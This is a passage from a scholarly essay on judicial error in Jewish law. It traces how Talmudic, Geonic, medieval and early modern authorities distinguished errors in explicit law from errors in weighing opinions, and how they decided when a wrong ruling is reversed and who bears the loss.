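For a weighing error, the Mishneh Torah repeats Rav Papa's example, including the condition that nobody has explicitly decided the dispute, but makes two changes. The judge must be unaware of the practice, and the practice must have spread "in all the world", a much stricter requirement than Rashi's majority. If ten courts split seven to three, a ruling that follows the three is a weighing error under Rashi's definition but not under the wording of the Mishneh Torah. Maimonides may therefore have kept his earlier opinion that weighing errors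 are rare and expressed it through a narrower definition. Or he may have changed his mind, or seen no need for a historical remark in a code. He clearly did not regard the category as obsolete, since he went on to set out when such a ruling is reversed and when the judge pays.

The two works are also compatible on proof. In the commentary, an error cannot be proved when the judge has drawn a reasonable inference and nothing contradicts it. In the code, a universal practice contradicts the inference, so a court can identify the error well enough to undo the ruling of an expert whom the litigants accepted.

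### Islamic theories of legal analogy

Unlike Rav Papa, Sherira and Maimonides described judicial error in terms of reasoning from settled law to new cases. David argues that they took this approach from Islamic legal theory. Jurists writing in Arabic distinguished *nass*, the text of revelation, from *qiyas*, the analogy a jurist uses to extend it. Shafi'i (d. 820), whose *Risala* is among the earliest accounts of legal reasoning, held that every event has either a binding rule or some indication of one. Where there is no rule, the jurist must search for the answer by *ijtihad*, an effort of reasoning that Shafi'i equated with *qiyas*.

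That gives the law two layers. A judge who contradicts the first has departed from a text. In the second, it is much harder to say who is wrong, because the jurist is reasoning about questions the text doesn't settle. Sunni jurists accepted that he could be mistaken, whereas Shi'is claimed that the reasoning of the imam, the community's divinely guided leader, was free from error. A well-known tradition promises one reward to a person who errs in his own judgment and a double reward to one who gets it right.

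Al-Ghazali, a theologian who died in 1111, compared such a mistake to giving alms to a man who seems poor but is secretly rich. The donor commits no sin, because he acted on a reasonable guess. Shafi'i held that God tests people's obedience by whether they make the effort, as he does through their other duties.

The case for Islamic influence is strongest for Maimonides. He wrote his commentary in Arabic, and David's later chapter on the subject, *Error and Tolerance* (2014), points out that Maimonides' two categories correspond to *nass* and *qiyas* in Islamic jurisprudence. The evidence for Sherira is more indirect. He led an academy that had moved to Baghdad, and he used the image of roots and branches, but David concedes that he gave the words a slightly different meaning from the usual Islamic one. The closest Muslim parallel David cites, al-Amidi, died in 1233, more than two centuries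 after Sherira, so his work can show that the two ways of thinking were alike but not where Sherira found his.

Some scholars think borrowing also went the other way and derive the word *qiyas* from the Hebrew *hekkesh*, a term for comparing biblical passages, though others reject the derivation. David opens his chapter *Halakhic Comparative Jurisprudence* (2014) with a historian's warning that finding the source of an idea explains very little about it. It may matter more that accepting *qiyas* was contentious for a rabbi. Saadia Gaon, a generation before Sherira, had attacked it because the Karaites, Jews who rejected the oral tradition, used analogy instead of that tradition to interpret scripture. If David is right, Sherira adopted a method that Saadia had associated with heretics and used it to explain a passage of the Talmud.

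The Islamic tradition about reward concerns the merit of the jurist who tried. Sanhedrin 33a concerns what happens to the ruling, and a judge who errs in weighing may have to pay for the error himself. Neither Sherira nor Maimonides promises him a reward in the passages David translates. The Islamic tradition helps explain why people might respect an honest mistake, but it doesn't explain why the losing litigant should bear it.

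### Why treat the errors differently

The losing party is out the same amount whichever mistake the judge made, so the difference in treatment needs a reason. The most common one is that an explicit-law error can be proved. A court can point to the line of the Mishnah that the judge missed, whereas a judge who weighed two opinions can always say that he found the one he followed more convincing. Maimonides makes the same point when he remarks that nobody can establish a weighing error.

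But Rav Papa's example does have a standard that anyone can apply, which is general practice. If judges everywhere charge the landlord and this one charged the tenant, a few witnesses could prove that he departed from that practice. The argument from proof therefore works for the basket, where there is no practice, but fails for the one case that the Talmud calls a weighing error.

A defender can answer that proving a departure from practice does not prove a mistake about the law, because the majority may have chosen the weaker opinion. Washofsky accepts something like this when he says that the ruling against general practice remains valid because nobody can declare it plainly contrary to law. Michael Abraham goes further in *Autonomy*, a lecture series on independence in Jewish law. He treats general practice as only a sign, and says the error is judging badly, which a person can do without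 contradicting any text. On that view the sign can be wrong, so the proof is always somewhat uncertain.

This saves a weaker version of the argument. It gives a reason to be cautious about reversing a weighing error, but not to refuse when the evidence is overwhelming, for example when the practice is universal and the judge himself admits he would have followed it.

David draws a comparison with Roman law in a note. Roman jurists excused mistakes of fact more readily than mistakes of law, because they held that law is certain and people can find it out, while facts can deceive even the careful. By the same reasoning, a judge has no excuse for missing a text but some excuse for not knowing what his colleagues do. That excuse is a reason to spare the judge from paying, but it does not explain why the winner keeps the money. Practice was also not always harder to discover than a text. A judge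 in fourth-century Babylonia could perhaps ask a colleague about local custom more easily than he could recall every saying of Rav.

Some of the disagreement goes back to whether the halakhah has one right answer to each question. Lamm and Kirschenbaum set out both positions. If there is one answer, a wrong ruling falsifies the will of God, and letting it stand seems scandalous. If several answers can be valid, a ruling on the less-followed side of a dispute may be as good as its rival and need no correction. Lamm and Kirschenbaum judge that the greater weight of authority favours the second position, relying mainly on the story of the oven of Akhnai, in which the sages outvote Rabbi Eliezer although a voice from heaven has sided with him. Nissim of Gerona concluded from the story that the sages had to follow their own reasoning even when they knew it was the opposite of the truth.

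If a question has several valid answers, that would explain why the ruling stands, but it would also make it odd to call the ruling an error or hold the judge liable for it. Ben Menahem (2023), in *Dworcules, Jewish Law, and the Doctrine of Legal Error*, argues that calling a ruling mistaken means judging a position, which fits badly with a culture whose ideal is that both sides speak the words of the living God. He thinks the Talmudic test is mainly procedural, and points to the Mishnah's contrast between a learned judge and a layman.

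Abraham still holds that there is a single right answer, but defends the tolerance on other grounds. He argues that a qualified person has a duty to act on his own understanding, and that others should respect this, within limits, even when they think he is wrong. This argument fits a judge who knowingly disagrees with his colleagues' practice much better than it fits Maimonides' judge, who did not know that a general practice existed. Had he known, he would probably have followed it, so reversing his ruling would hardly override his convictions.

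The judge's authority seems to be the better explanation. Where the sages left a dispute open, the judge has the power to choose, and his choice counts as a ruling even if he chose badly. Where they settled the matter, he has no such power, so his decision does not count as a ruling. Shapira finds this position in Resh Lakish and compares it to that of the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that judges apply clear rules and use discretion where the rules run out. Explaining the distinction by authority also accounts for the judge's liability, since he can have the power to choose and use it carelessly. It does not settle how strong a practice must become before it removes that power.

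### Four rulings

Sanhedrin 33a treats Rabbi Tarfon's prohibition of the cow as an explicit-law error, and Shapira's reading gives the same result, because the ruling contradicted the law. Rabbi Tarfon's early date is less of an obstacle to this classification if "mishnah" means oral teaching. If teachers were not yet passing the rule on, the case looks more like the basket, because he had wrongly compared a cow without a womb to animals with fatal defects. Under Maimonides' commentary, the ruling would then stand as a possible analogy. Sherira would ask whether some established ruling already resembled the case.

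A second ruling concerns a widow's *ketubah*, the sum that a marriage contract promises a wife. In the Jerusalem Talmud's discussion of Ketubot 9:2, a man has died leaving property in other people's hands, and both his widow and his heirs claim it. Rabbi Tarfon would give such property to the weakest claimant. Rabbi Akiva objects that there is no mercy in judgment and awards it to the heirs, who alone need no oath. The local court awarded the property to the widow, who was poor. Resh Lakish held that the court had erred, and he had servants of the patriarch, the head of the Jewish community, take the property from her and return it to the heirs. Rabbi Yohanan said that Resh Lakish had not done well.

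Two tannaim disagree here, so the case resembles Rav Papa's. But under a general rule, the halakhah follows Rabbi Akiva against a single colleague. If that rule decides the dispute, the court contradicted settled law, but if it is only a guide for disputes that nobody has decided individually, the court made a weighing error at most. The Babylonian Talmud explains the quarrel in almost these terms, with Resh Lakish taking the rule as law and Rabbi Yohanan taking it as an inclination from which a judge could depart. David generally describes tolerable errors as departures from teachings fixed only by second-order principles, which would support Rabbi Yohanan's view of the award. Maimonides' condition that nobody has decided the dispute "explicitly" would support it too, although someone could argue that a rule covering all of Rabbi Akiva's disputes is explicit enough.

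Sherira and Maimonides disagree most clearly about the third ruling, on Dana's basket. Under Sherira's account, a judge who missed the true resemblance made an explicit-law error. Under Maimonides's commentary on the Mishnah, nobody can show that the judge erred. In the Mishneh Torah, the case fits the definition of neither kind of error, since there is no text, dispute or practice.

The hardest ruling to classify is one that orders someone to pay when the Talmud left the question open. Amoraim sometimes raise a question and leave it unresolved, and the editors mark this with the word *teiku*, roughly "let it stand". Suppose they ask whether a borrower who leaves a bicycle in the owner's yard without telling her has returned it, and the discussion ends in *teiku*. Thieves then take the bicycle from the yard, and the judge orders the borrower to pay.

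Rav Papa's example does not quite fit, because no sage took a side. The case also differs from the basket, which the Talmud does not discuss, because here the Talmud's editors recorded that the question had no answer. A rule that the Mishnah does settle also applies: whoever wants to take money from another person must bring the proof. Abraham reports a similar ruling by the Rosh, that when great authorities disagree and a judge cannot decide between them by clear proofs, he may not take money from a litigant on the basis of a doubt. The Rosh was writing about disputes between authorities, so applying his ruling to an unanswered question is an inference, but a natural one.

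A judge who guessed or overlooked the *teiku* has therefore made an error very close to an explicit-law one, because he treated a doubt as a reason to take money, which is a mistake whatever the truth about the yard.

If the judge instead believed he had found a proof, he was not in doubt himself, and Abraham cites an opinion that rules for doubtful cases apply only when the judge has no position of his own. His ruling would then be at most a weighing error. The borrower could reply that the amoraim probably knew the same sources and did not think they settled the matter. Much would depend on how good the proof was. If there was none, the borrower does not have to establish that he returned the bicycle properly, only that the question was open, and the page of the Talmud is enough to show that.

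## Whether later rulings count as explicit law: the Geonim, the Rosh and the codes

Medieval jurists agreed that a judge who contradicts the Talmud has made an explicit-law error, so a contrary passage in the Talmud is enough to reopen the case of the returned bicycle. They disagreed about whether the same rule applied to later works. By the twelfth century these included several hundred years of the Geonim's letters answering legal questions, and scholars in Spain, Provence and the Rhineland were adding digests and commentaries. A litigant who lost his case and then found a Gaon's letter in his favour had good reason to ask whether it had the same authority as the Mishnah.

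### The quarrel in Provence

The debate starts with a view that Zerahiah ha-Levi, a twelfth-century Provençal scholar known as Razah, had heard attributed to a great sage of the previous generation, whose name is lost. The sage held that judges no longer made weighing errors, because the Talmud and the Geonim had between them decided every law. A judge who got the law wrong had therefore always made an explicit-law error. Washofsky explains that on this view the law is clear and available to everyone, so every mistake is serious enough to annul the ruling and give the loser a new trial.

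Maimonides also thought that errors in weighing opinions had become rare, but his reason was that nobody could prove an error where the Talmud was silent. The sage held that an error could always be proved, because the answer would be in a book.

Razah rejected the sage's view. He limited errors in explicit law to those that can be shown explicitly and beyond doubt from the Mishnah or the Talmud, in a passage that Abraham goes through line by line in *Authority and Change in Halakha, Lesson 8*. In his view, a judge who contradicts something merely inferred from the Talmud has made an error in weighing opinions.

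Razah's example is a case in Sanhedrin 29b about a rich man whom people called "a mouse lying on dinars". On his deathbed he named people he owed money to, and they later sued his heirs. Rabbi Yishmael son of Rabbi Yosei believed the dying man and ordered the heirs to pay. They had paid half when the claimants took them to Rabbi Hiyya for the rest. Rabbi Hiyya thought that the man might have invented the debts so that his children would not look rich, and he let the heirs keep what they still had. When they asked whether they could also recover the first half, he told them that an elder had already ruled. He left the earlier ruling in place although he thought it was wrong, which is how the Talmud's formula treats a weighing error.

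Razah put most Geonic rulings in the same category. When a Gaon had followed his own inclination rather than a clear law in the Talmud, his ruling had the status of general practice, so a judge who contradicted it had erred in weighing. This still gave the Geonim considerable authority, because Rashi's test was what most judges do, and one Gaon's letter is not much evidence of that. Razah seems to have assumed that judges everywhere followed the Geonim.

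Razah's narrow definition also fits his reason for voiding these rulings. According to the summary of medieval positions in Dafyomi.co.il's *When Must a Judge Pay for His Mistake?*, he holds that a court reverses an explicit-law error because it is a total mistake, on which nobody may rely. Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century Catalan scholar, replied that not everyone knows all the early rabbinic commentaries, the Tosefta and the Talmud, yet a mistake about any of them counts as an error in explicit law. They were arguing about who pays for the loss, but the reply also weakens Razah's position on the Geonim. If a judge can err in explicit law by missing an obscure line of the Tosefta, the obscurity of a Gaon's letter is no reason to treat it differently, and Razah would have to rely on the letter's lower rank instead.

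Abraham ben David of Posquières, known as Rabad, took the unnamed sage's side in his book of criticisms of Razah's work. He wrote that a judge who contradicts the Geonim because he has not heard what they said, and who would have changed his mind if he had, has certainly made an explicit-law error. He was "close to saying" the same of a judge who knows the Gaon's ruling and rejects it because he reads the Talmud differently. He thought nobody in his day had permission to overturn a Gaon's ruling by his own reasoning.

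Rabad allowed one exception, which translators understand differently. Washofsky translates it as a well-known halakhic controversy, which would mean that other authorities had already opposed the Gaon. In Abraham's lectures it is a well-known difficulty, which could be a single objection, perhaps raised by a lone judge, so strong that everyone recognised it. The choice may matter little in practice, since Abraham takes Rabad to mean that such difficulties do not occur, because the Geonim did not make mistakes of that kind.

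The position was odd coming from Rabad, who had made his name by departing from Geonic readings of the Talmud. Washofsky reports the historian Haym Soloveitchik's suggestion that Rabad was only describing the practice of scholars of his day, who almost never discarded a Geonic doctrine. Washofsky doubts that this fully explains the inconsistency. He thinks Rabad may simply have been attacking Razah wherever he looked vulnerable, without meaning to follow the criticism himself. Relations between the two men were icy. Razah was being consistent, since he objected elsewhere to communities that treated Isaac Alfasi's digest of the Talmud as the automatic standard of correct law.

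Menahem Meiri, who wrote in southern France around 1300, also denied that a matter decided by the Geonim counts as explicit law. Washofsky finds this significant because Meiri usually relied heavily on Rabad. The evidence is slight, but together with Rabad's own hesitant wording it suggests that Rabad's second step never had much support, even among his admirers.

### The Rosh on ignorance and dissent

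The Rosh studied in Germany under Meir of Rothenburg, arrived in Spain in 1305 and ran an academy in Toledo until he died. Washofsky describes the Rosh's unease at Spanish judges who ruled straight from Maimonides' code, which gives neither sources nor arguments. In one of his responsa, the Rosh criticized Maimonides for writing like a prophet.

In his comment on Sanhedrin 4:6, the Rosh quotes Razah and Rabad and then considers a judge who ruled without knowing what the Geonim had said. If the judge hears their words, finds them right and admits his mistake, he has erred in explicit law and the ruling is reversed. This is the first step of Rabad's position. The Rosh extends it to the sages of every later generation, who, he says, are not reed cutters in the bog either. A judge can therefore err in explicit law by overlooking the opinion of a contemporary scholar.

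The Rosh did not accept Rabad's second step. He held that a judge who hears the Geonim's words and does not find them right may overrule them if he can bring proofs that the scholars of his own time accept. A person may "overturn and build", even against the Geonim, on any matter that the Talmud of Rav Ashi and Ravina does not settle, but the judge's disagreement makes no difference where the Talmud has settled the matter.

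The Rosh supports this freedom with a saying from the Talmud, "Jephthah in his generation is like Samuel in his generation." Jephthah was a minor military leader in the Book of Judges, and Samuel was a great prophet. The Talmudic passage, which Sefaria has in translation, compares Gideon, Samson and Jephthah with Moses, Aaron and Samuel. It concludes that people must obey even the least distinguished leader, once appointed, as they would the greatest. The saying was therefore originally an instruction to the public, and the Rosh used it to support the judge's freedom. This extension seems fair, because if the public may not reject a judge on the ground that Samuel was better, the judge can hardly refuse to decide on that ground. Abraham points out that the saying gives the lesser man authority without implying that he is as learned.

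His other argument is that later amoraim often disagreed with earlier ones, and jurists generally follow the later view because the later scholar knew his predecessors' reasoning as well as his own and could decide between them. The Rosh adds that people take practical rulings from the amoraim even though the tannaim were greater. Elsewhere, in the passage translated in Sefaria's *Rosh, Bava Metzia 3:10*, he says that the preference for later scholars applies only from Abaye and Rava, in the fourth century, onwards, and that before them the law did not follow a student against his teacher. This limit doesn't affect his argument about the Geonim, since every judge dealing with a Geonic ruling lived long after Abaye and Rava.

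Rav Ashi told Ravina, without any condition, that their own statements counted as explicit law. The Rosh reads a condition into this retort. In his view, Rav Ashi meant that a judge who had not known their opinion, and who found it right when he heard it, was like someone who had erred in explicit law. A judge who disagreed with them was free to do so, as amoraim constantly did. The Talmud's wording does not require this reading, but it helps with the puzzle about the disagreements between Rav and Samuel. If overlooking their sayings matters only when the judge would have accepted them, he can follow one against the other without error.

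If later scholars know their predecessors' reasons and may decide between them, the same argument would let a modern judge overrule the Talmud. The Rosh therefore needs a separate reason for a cut-off at Ravina. The Vilna Gaon, the eighteenth-century Lithuanian scholar Elijah ben Solomon, relied on a Talmudic statement that Rav Ashi and Ravina were "the end of instruction", in a note that The Jewish Link, a New Jersey newspaper, discusses. Karo, in his commentary on Maimonides, explained that later generations agreed not to dispute the Mishnah once it was complete, and afterwards accepted the Talmud in the same way. Abraham also favours acceptance as the explanation, and thinks people could accept the Talmud because it contains many opinions and few final answers. They gave up less by submitting to it than they would have by submitting to a code.

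The Rosh did not allow every judge to dissent. When two great authorities disagree, a judge may not follow whichever he likes, and the Rosh calls a decision made that way a false judgment. Only a judge who can decide by clear proofs may choose between them. Any other judge must leave disputed money where it is.

### The basket and the Gaon's letter

No source settled the case of Dana's basket, which the neighbour never used and thieves took along with the borrowed bicycle. Suppose now that a Gaon once wrote in a letter that anything an owner leaves attached to a borrowed article is there for safekeeping, so a careful borrower does not pay if it is stolen. The Talmud does not discuss the point, and the judge orders the neighbour to pay for the basket.

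Afterwards the neighbour's cousin finds the letter, which the judge has never seen. The judge reads it, thinks the Gaon is right and says that his own ruling was wrong. Under the Rosh's rule this is an error in explicit law, and the court reverses the ruling.

In a second version, the judge knew the Gaon's letter when he ruled. He thinks the Gaon overlooked the convenience of having a basket to hand, which the neighbour enjoyed whether or not he put anything in it, and he supports this with a Talmudic passage. The other scholars in the region find the proof sound. Dana keeps the money, and the judge has made no error. The order to pay, the letter and the facts are the same as in the first version, but the outcome differs because this judge had a proof against the Gaon's view.

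In a third version, the judge ruled without knowing that two Geonim had disagreed about baskets, and when he finds out, he cannot decide which of them was right. If most scholars follow the Gaon who would have excused the neighbour, the judge has made a weighing error. If nobody can establish which view most scholars follow, the Rosh says that there is no error. Nimukei Yosef, a fifteenth-century Spanish commentary, treats questions that the Talmud left open with *teiku* differently, and counts it as an explicit-law error when a judge takes money from someone on such a question. This is presumably because the *teiku* is written in the Talmud, which binds the judge, while the Geonim's disagreement is recorded in books that do not.

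The medieval positions can be set against the first two versions. Each entry assumes that the Talmud does not settle the matter.

| Authority | Judge did not know the Gaon's ruling and would have accepted it | Judge knew the ruling and rejected it with good proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The unnamed sage | Explicit-law error | Explicit-law error, if his words cover more than ignorance |
| Razah | Weighing error | His remarks concern mistakes, not deliberate dissent |
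| Rabad | Explicit-law error | Close to an explicit-law error, unless there is a well-known difficulty |
| Meiri | Not an explicit-law error | Not an explicit-law error |
| The Rosh | Explicit-law error | No error |

The Rosh reverses more rulings on account of the Geonim than Razah does, although the Rosh gives them no binding authority and Razah gives their opinions the standing of general practice. Razah considers how authoritative the source is, while the Rosh lets even a source with no authority over the judge undo a ruling if reading it makes the judge see that he was wrong.

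### Whether the judge would have accepted it

The Rosh's rule works smoothly as long as the judge is alive, honest and ready to admit his mistake. The Talmud has a precedent for asking him. Rava told two of his students that if they saw an objection to one of his written verdicts, they should not tear it up until they had come to him, and he would either give them his reason or retract. After his death they should not tear it up, since he might have had an answer, but they should not learn from it either, since a judge must go by what his own eyes see. Sefaria's notes to Choshen Mishpat 25 cite the story as support for a judge's independence. The story also suggests leaving a ruling in place when nobody can ask the judge about it. Under that approach the neighbour would lose his chance of recovery if the judge died before the cousin found the letter.

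A living judge may not be impartial about his own state of mind. He may be too proud to admit that the Gaon persuaded him. He may also gain by admitting it, since under Karo's payment rules a judge owes nothing for an explicit-law error but must pay for some weighing errors. If he says that he would certainly have followed the letter, Dana loses the money and the judge owes nothing.

It is also unclear what the judge has to admit. In Washofsky's wording, he would surely have ruled differently *had he known* of the decision. As Abraham reads the Rosh, the judge must find the opinion right when he hears it now. The two conditions usually give the same result, but in the ten years since the trial a judge may have come to respect the Geonim more, or learned a new argument that convinces him. If he accepts the opinion today but would have dismissed it then, Washofsky's wording leaves the ruling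 in place, while the Rosh's words, on Abraham's reading, would seem to reverse it.

Which wording fits better depends on why the ruling is overturned, which Abraham has explained in two ways. In one lecture series he says that an explicit-law error, as the Rosh uses the term, means negligence, because a judge ought to know what others have written. In another he compares it to a transaction made by mistake: the judge admits that he would have ruled differently with the information, so the ruling was never what he intended. Negligence does not explain why the judge's agreement matters, since a judge who fails to look up the Geonim is equally careless whether or not they would have persuaded him. The comparison to a mistaken transaction does explain this, but on its own it would also undo a ruling whenever the judge thought of a better argument the following week, without any new source. The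 Rosh speaks only of a judge who did not know another scholar's words. Probably both ideas apply, and a ruling is overturned when the judge missed something that he could have found and that would have changed his mind.

This also helps with a problem about weighing errors. A judge who learns that general practice goes against him will often say that he would have followed it had he known. If that were enough to make his mistake an error in explicit law, every weighing error of Rav Papa's kind would be one. For the Rosh, a weighing error is made by a judge who cannot decide between the authorities himself. Such a judge follows the greater number of scholars, and learning how many disagree with him does not show him that his ruling was wrong, whereas being convinced by the Gaon's reasoning does.

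The Rosh's condition for a dissenting judge, that his contemporaries accept his proofs, might mean that they must agree with him or only that they must find his argument respectable. Abraham explains weighing errors by comparing them with medical negligence, where the court asks whether the doctor's choice of treatment was within reasonable bounds, not whether other doctors would have made the same choice. The comparison suits the Rosh's condition too. A judge who needed most of his contemporaries to agree with him would have little freedom to dissent, but if he needed nobody's acceptance, any stubborn judge could protect a bad ruling by refusing to be persuaded.

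### Karo's code and the Rema's gloss

Karo opens Choshen Mishpat 25 with Maimonides' definition of an explicit-law error, but he adds the words of the *poskim* (the codifiers and other authorities who decide the law) to the Mishnah and the Talmud. The notes in Sefaria trace the addition to the Tur, which cites the Rosh, and to Karo's own commentary on Maimonides.

Karo left out the Rosh's condition. Read literally, his sentence makes a judge who contradicts Maimonides or Alfasi as wrong as one who contradicts the Mishnah, even if he knows their opinions and can refute them. That would be close to Rabad's second step. Karo may have meant only the ordinary case of a judge who had not consulted them, as "erred" suggests, but he does not say so.

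In his gloss, the Rema adds that some allow a judge to differ from the authorities on a rule that does not appear in the Talmud, if compelling proofs convince him and his contemporaries that the law is otherwise. He credits this view to the Tur in the name of the Rosh. Abraham finds it significant that this permission is printed in the Shulchan Arukh, the book that people most often describe as binding.

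The Rema then adds a limit from Israel Isserlein, a fifteenth-century Austrian rabbi. A judge should not rule leniently where works accepted by most Jewish communities are strict, unless he has learned from his teachers that people do not observe that stringency. The reasoning appears to go back to the Talmud's rules about prohibitions. As Nissim of Gerona summarised them, once a court's prohibition has spread among most of the people, even a greater court cannot later cancel it. If it has not spread, a greater court may cancel it, but a lesser court may do so only if most people were unable to keep it.

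Suppose the accepted codes forbid a repair to a cooking pot and a rabbi has strong proofs that it is harmless. Under the gloss, he must still forbid it unless his own teachers had permitted it. If the codes allowed the repair and he had proofs against it, the gloss would not prevent him from forbidding it.

Joshua Falk, whose commentary on Choshen Mishpat is called the Sma, confined the limit to ritual law. He wrote that in money cases the claimant has to produce evidence. Leniency is also hard to define between two litigants, because a ruling that is lenient to the neighbour is strict with Dana. A judge with convincing proofs can therefore depart from the codes more freely in a money dispute, such as one over a basket, than in a ritual question, such as one about a pot.

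### Bacharach's order of authorities

"The words of the *poskim*" is a vague phrase, because the *poskim* disagree with each other, and Karo does not say which of them a judge must not contradict. Yair Bacharach, a German rabbi who died in 1702, gave an answer in the additions to his responsa, *Chavot Yair*. He worked outward from Karo's text to the notes around it. The Hebrew summary beside the chapter in Sefaria gives these rules:

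1. Where Karo states a rule plainly and no later authority disputes it, it counts as explicit law.
2. Where the Rema reports a dissenting view and agrees with it, that view counts as explicit law in the countries that follow him.
3. Where the Rema writes "some say" and does not decide, the decision of the Sma and the Shakh counts as explicit law.
4. Where the Sma and the Shakh disagree, the judge should follow the Shakh, even to order a payment.
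5. Where none of them decides, the judge should not take money from the person who has it. If he has already done so on the strength of the Rema's gloss, the court does not return the money, since otherwise the Rema would have had no reason to record the opinion.

Bacharach had some reservations about the fourth rule. He had heard that it was very hard to order payment contrary to the Sma, and he admitted that one might have expected a ruling that followed the Sma at least not to count as an error in explicit law. He kept the rule because the law follows later authorities, and the Shakh was later than the Sma. He seems to have made an exception for judges who can see, for a sound reason, that the Shakh was wrong to depart from the Sma.

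Bacharach and, earlier, the Rosh both relied on the principle that the law follows later authorities, because the later scholar has read the earlier one and answered him. The Rosh counted the judge himself as the latest scholar, so he let judges depart from the Geonim. Bacharach used the principle to bind judges to the Shakh, since he expected a judge to look up who wrote last.

His second rule lets explicit law vary by place. If Karo and the Rema disagree, the same ruling could be void in Kraków and valid in Safed. The law of the Mishnah had never varied in this way, although general practice always could, at least on Rashi's definition.

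Bacharach concluded that he did not know what a weighing error would look like in his own time, at least one where the judges had certainly erred, because everything in the books of the *poskim* now counted as explicit law. The unnamed sage had made the same claim some five hundred years earlier, when there were fewer such books. Karo had not gone so far, since the second paragraph of his chapter still defines weighing errors in Maimonides' words and sets out their consequences.

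The claim has the same problem as before, because scholars kept writing. Jonathan Eybeschütz's eighteenth-century commentary *Tummim* disputes the Shakh several times on chapter 25 alone. If the law follows the latest authority, Eybeschütz should replace the Shakh, and a later scholar should replace Eybeschütz. Until courts settle on one of them, a judge who follows the Shakh against a later commentator looks much like the judge in Rav Papa's example, where two named authorities disagree and no one has decided which is right.

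In money cases, a defendant who holds the disputed money can plead *kim li*, roughly "I hold by this opinion", if a respectable minority of authorities supports him. The claimant must then prove those authorities wrong. Abraham reports Eybeschütz's worry that the plea would leave monetary rulings with little meaning. The plea is also hard to reconcile with a strict ranking of authorities. A defendant cannot use it against a clear law in the Talmud, so any code he can use it against has less force than the Talmud. Jurists have disagreed about whether anyone may use it against the Shulchan Arukh.

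One way to reconcile Bacharach and the Rosh is to treat the ranking as a presumption about what an ordinary judge would have accepted. If a judge overlooked a plain rule in Karo, the court assumes that he would have followed it, so he does not have to testify about his state of mind. That removes most of the difficulties of proof. But the court no longer asks whether this particular judge would have accepted the rule, which is the question the Rosh's rule depends on, and a judge who would have disagreed has to say so and give his reasons.

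### How much precedent binds in practice

According to Washofsky, most scholars of Jewish law hold that it has no doctrine of binding precedent. In their view, earlier rulings may persuade a judge, as they do in continental European courts, but only the Talmud binds him. The two classic authorities for this view are Maimonides and the Rosh. The American scholar Joel Roth even calls the judge's duty to follow his own best understanding the indispensable principle of the whole system.

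Washofsky thinks this describes little more than the theory. The Rosh kept the freedom to dissent for judges who can settle a dispute by clear proofs, and Washofsky observes that few scholars feel so sure of themselves in a field that reveres its past masters. Most judges will not claim this ability, so their departures from established rulings will normally count as errors. Washofsky also points to eminent rabbis who could have claimed the freedom but instead argued that a judge ought to follow the great authorities of the past. They presented this as the right way to decide, not merely as a convenience. He concludes that the halakhah does not work as Roth describes.

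 In Washofsky's words, Jewish law as people live it is less what the Talmud says than "what the rabbis say it is".

The law can still change under deference, because a later judge can reinterpret a ruling that he is unwilling to reject. Washofsky's example is a responsum by Isaac ben Sheshet Perfet, a fourteenth-century Spanish rabbi, about a man's proposed marriage. The accepted view treated the case as one about the man's duty to have children, and the Talmud prohibited the match on that basis. Perfet reinterpreted a ruling by Rav Nahman so that the halakhah positively approved of the match. A judge who does this doesn't have to say that his predecessors were mistaken, and nobody can easily accuse him of overlooking them.

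Abraham gives a modern example of a book that is highly revered but is not explicit law. People say the *Mishnah Berurah*, Israel Meir Kagan's commentary on daily ritual law, is as though it had been written in the Chamber of Hewn Stone, where the high court sat in the Temple. Yet Avraham Karelitz, known as the Hazon Ish, often disagreed with the book, even though he did much to establish its standing in Israel. If the saying were literally true, he would have been a rebel against the high court. Abraham takes the saying to mean that an ordinary person can safely follow the book, and that a scholar who is able to dispute it may do so.

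Washofsky's evidence shows that rabbis usually defer and that many think they should, but not that a rabbi who declines to defer has made an error. The Rosh could have accepted nearly all of this evidence, since he never expected most judges to be capable of overruling the Geonim. The habit of deference matters more for the losing litigant. If he shows the judge a plain rule in the Shulchan Arukh that the judge had missed, the judge will nearly always give way, and the ruling is then void according to the Rosh, Karo and Bacharach alike. If the judge answers that he knows the rule and rejects it, he must defend himself with proofs, and the litigant's best hope is that other scholars find those proofs weak.

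## Undoing the ruling and deciding who pays

A loser who proves that the judge erred may still not recover his money. The winner may have spent it or left the country, and sometimes he is entitled to keep it even though the ruling was wrong. The outcome depends on the kind of error, the judge's standing, whether he handed over the property himself, and whether anyone can still get it back.

Maimonides turned these facts into a set of rules in chapter 6 of the laws of Sanhedrin, and Karo adopted them almost unchanged in the Shulchan Arukh, Choshen Mishpat 25. The Rosh combined the same facts differently, and the Rema recorded much of the Rosh's view in his glosses, so the chapter contains two systems.

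In one example, Simon claims that Reuben owes him 100 zuz, silver coins of the Talmudic period. The judge wrongly finds for Simon, and Simon gets the money. He may still live nearby and have the coins, or he may have taken them overseas.

### The rules in Maimonides and Karo

If the judge contradicted settled law, the court cancels the ruling, Simon returns the 100 zuz and the case starts again. If Simon has gone overseas, Reuben bears the loss. The judge owes him nothing because, according to Maimonides, the judge did not intend the loss he caused.

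After a weighing error, the result depends on the judge's standing. As before, the court reverses the ruling of an expert who held the exilarch's licence or whom both litigants had accepted, and the judge is exempt from paying if Simon is out of reach.

An expert who had neither the licence nor the litigants' acceptance gets less protection, as does a layman whom both sides accepted to judge them according to law. If such a judge only pronounced his ruling, the court still reverses it, but he must pay Reuben himself if Simon has gone. If he took Reuben's coins and gave them to Simon, the ruling stands, so Simon keeps the money even if he is still nearby, and the judge pays Reuben 100 zuz.

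A wrong ruling of this kind becomes final if the judge handed over the money himself. Alfasi, the eleventh-century codifier whom Maimonides largely follows here, explains that courts otherwise reverse such rulings so that the loser doesn't lose his money. A judge who handed over the money must repay the loser, so the loser doesn't need a reversal.

A layman whom the litigants did not accept has made no ruling that needs reversing, but he may still have to pay. If he himself handed Reuben's money to Simon, he must repay Reuben and then collect from Simon. If Simon cannot repay, the layman bears the loss. Maimonides's reason is that such a man intends to cause damage.

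The Rema adds that three laymen are like one expert. According to Dafyomi.co.il, Joshua Falk concluded in the Sma that three laymen whom the litigants accepted do not have to pay for a weighing error. A single layman whom they accepted is still liable for such an error.

### The Rosh's rules

The Rosh followed Rav Sheshet, so a ruling based on a weighing error stands and Simon keeps the money. An expert judge who had a licence or the litigants' acceptance does not have to compensate Reuben. An expert with neither must pay, and so must a layman the litigants accepted, whether or not he touched the coins.

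The Rosh agrees that after an explicit-law error, the court takes the money back from Simon. But if Simon has gone, the judge pays, because the Rosh holds people liable for losses they cause indirectly. In his gloss on this point, the Rema says only that "some disagree" with Karo's exemption.

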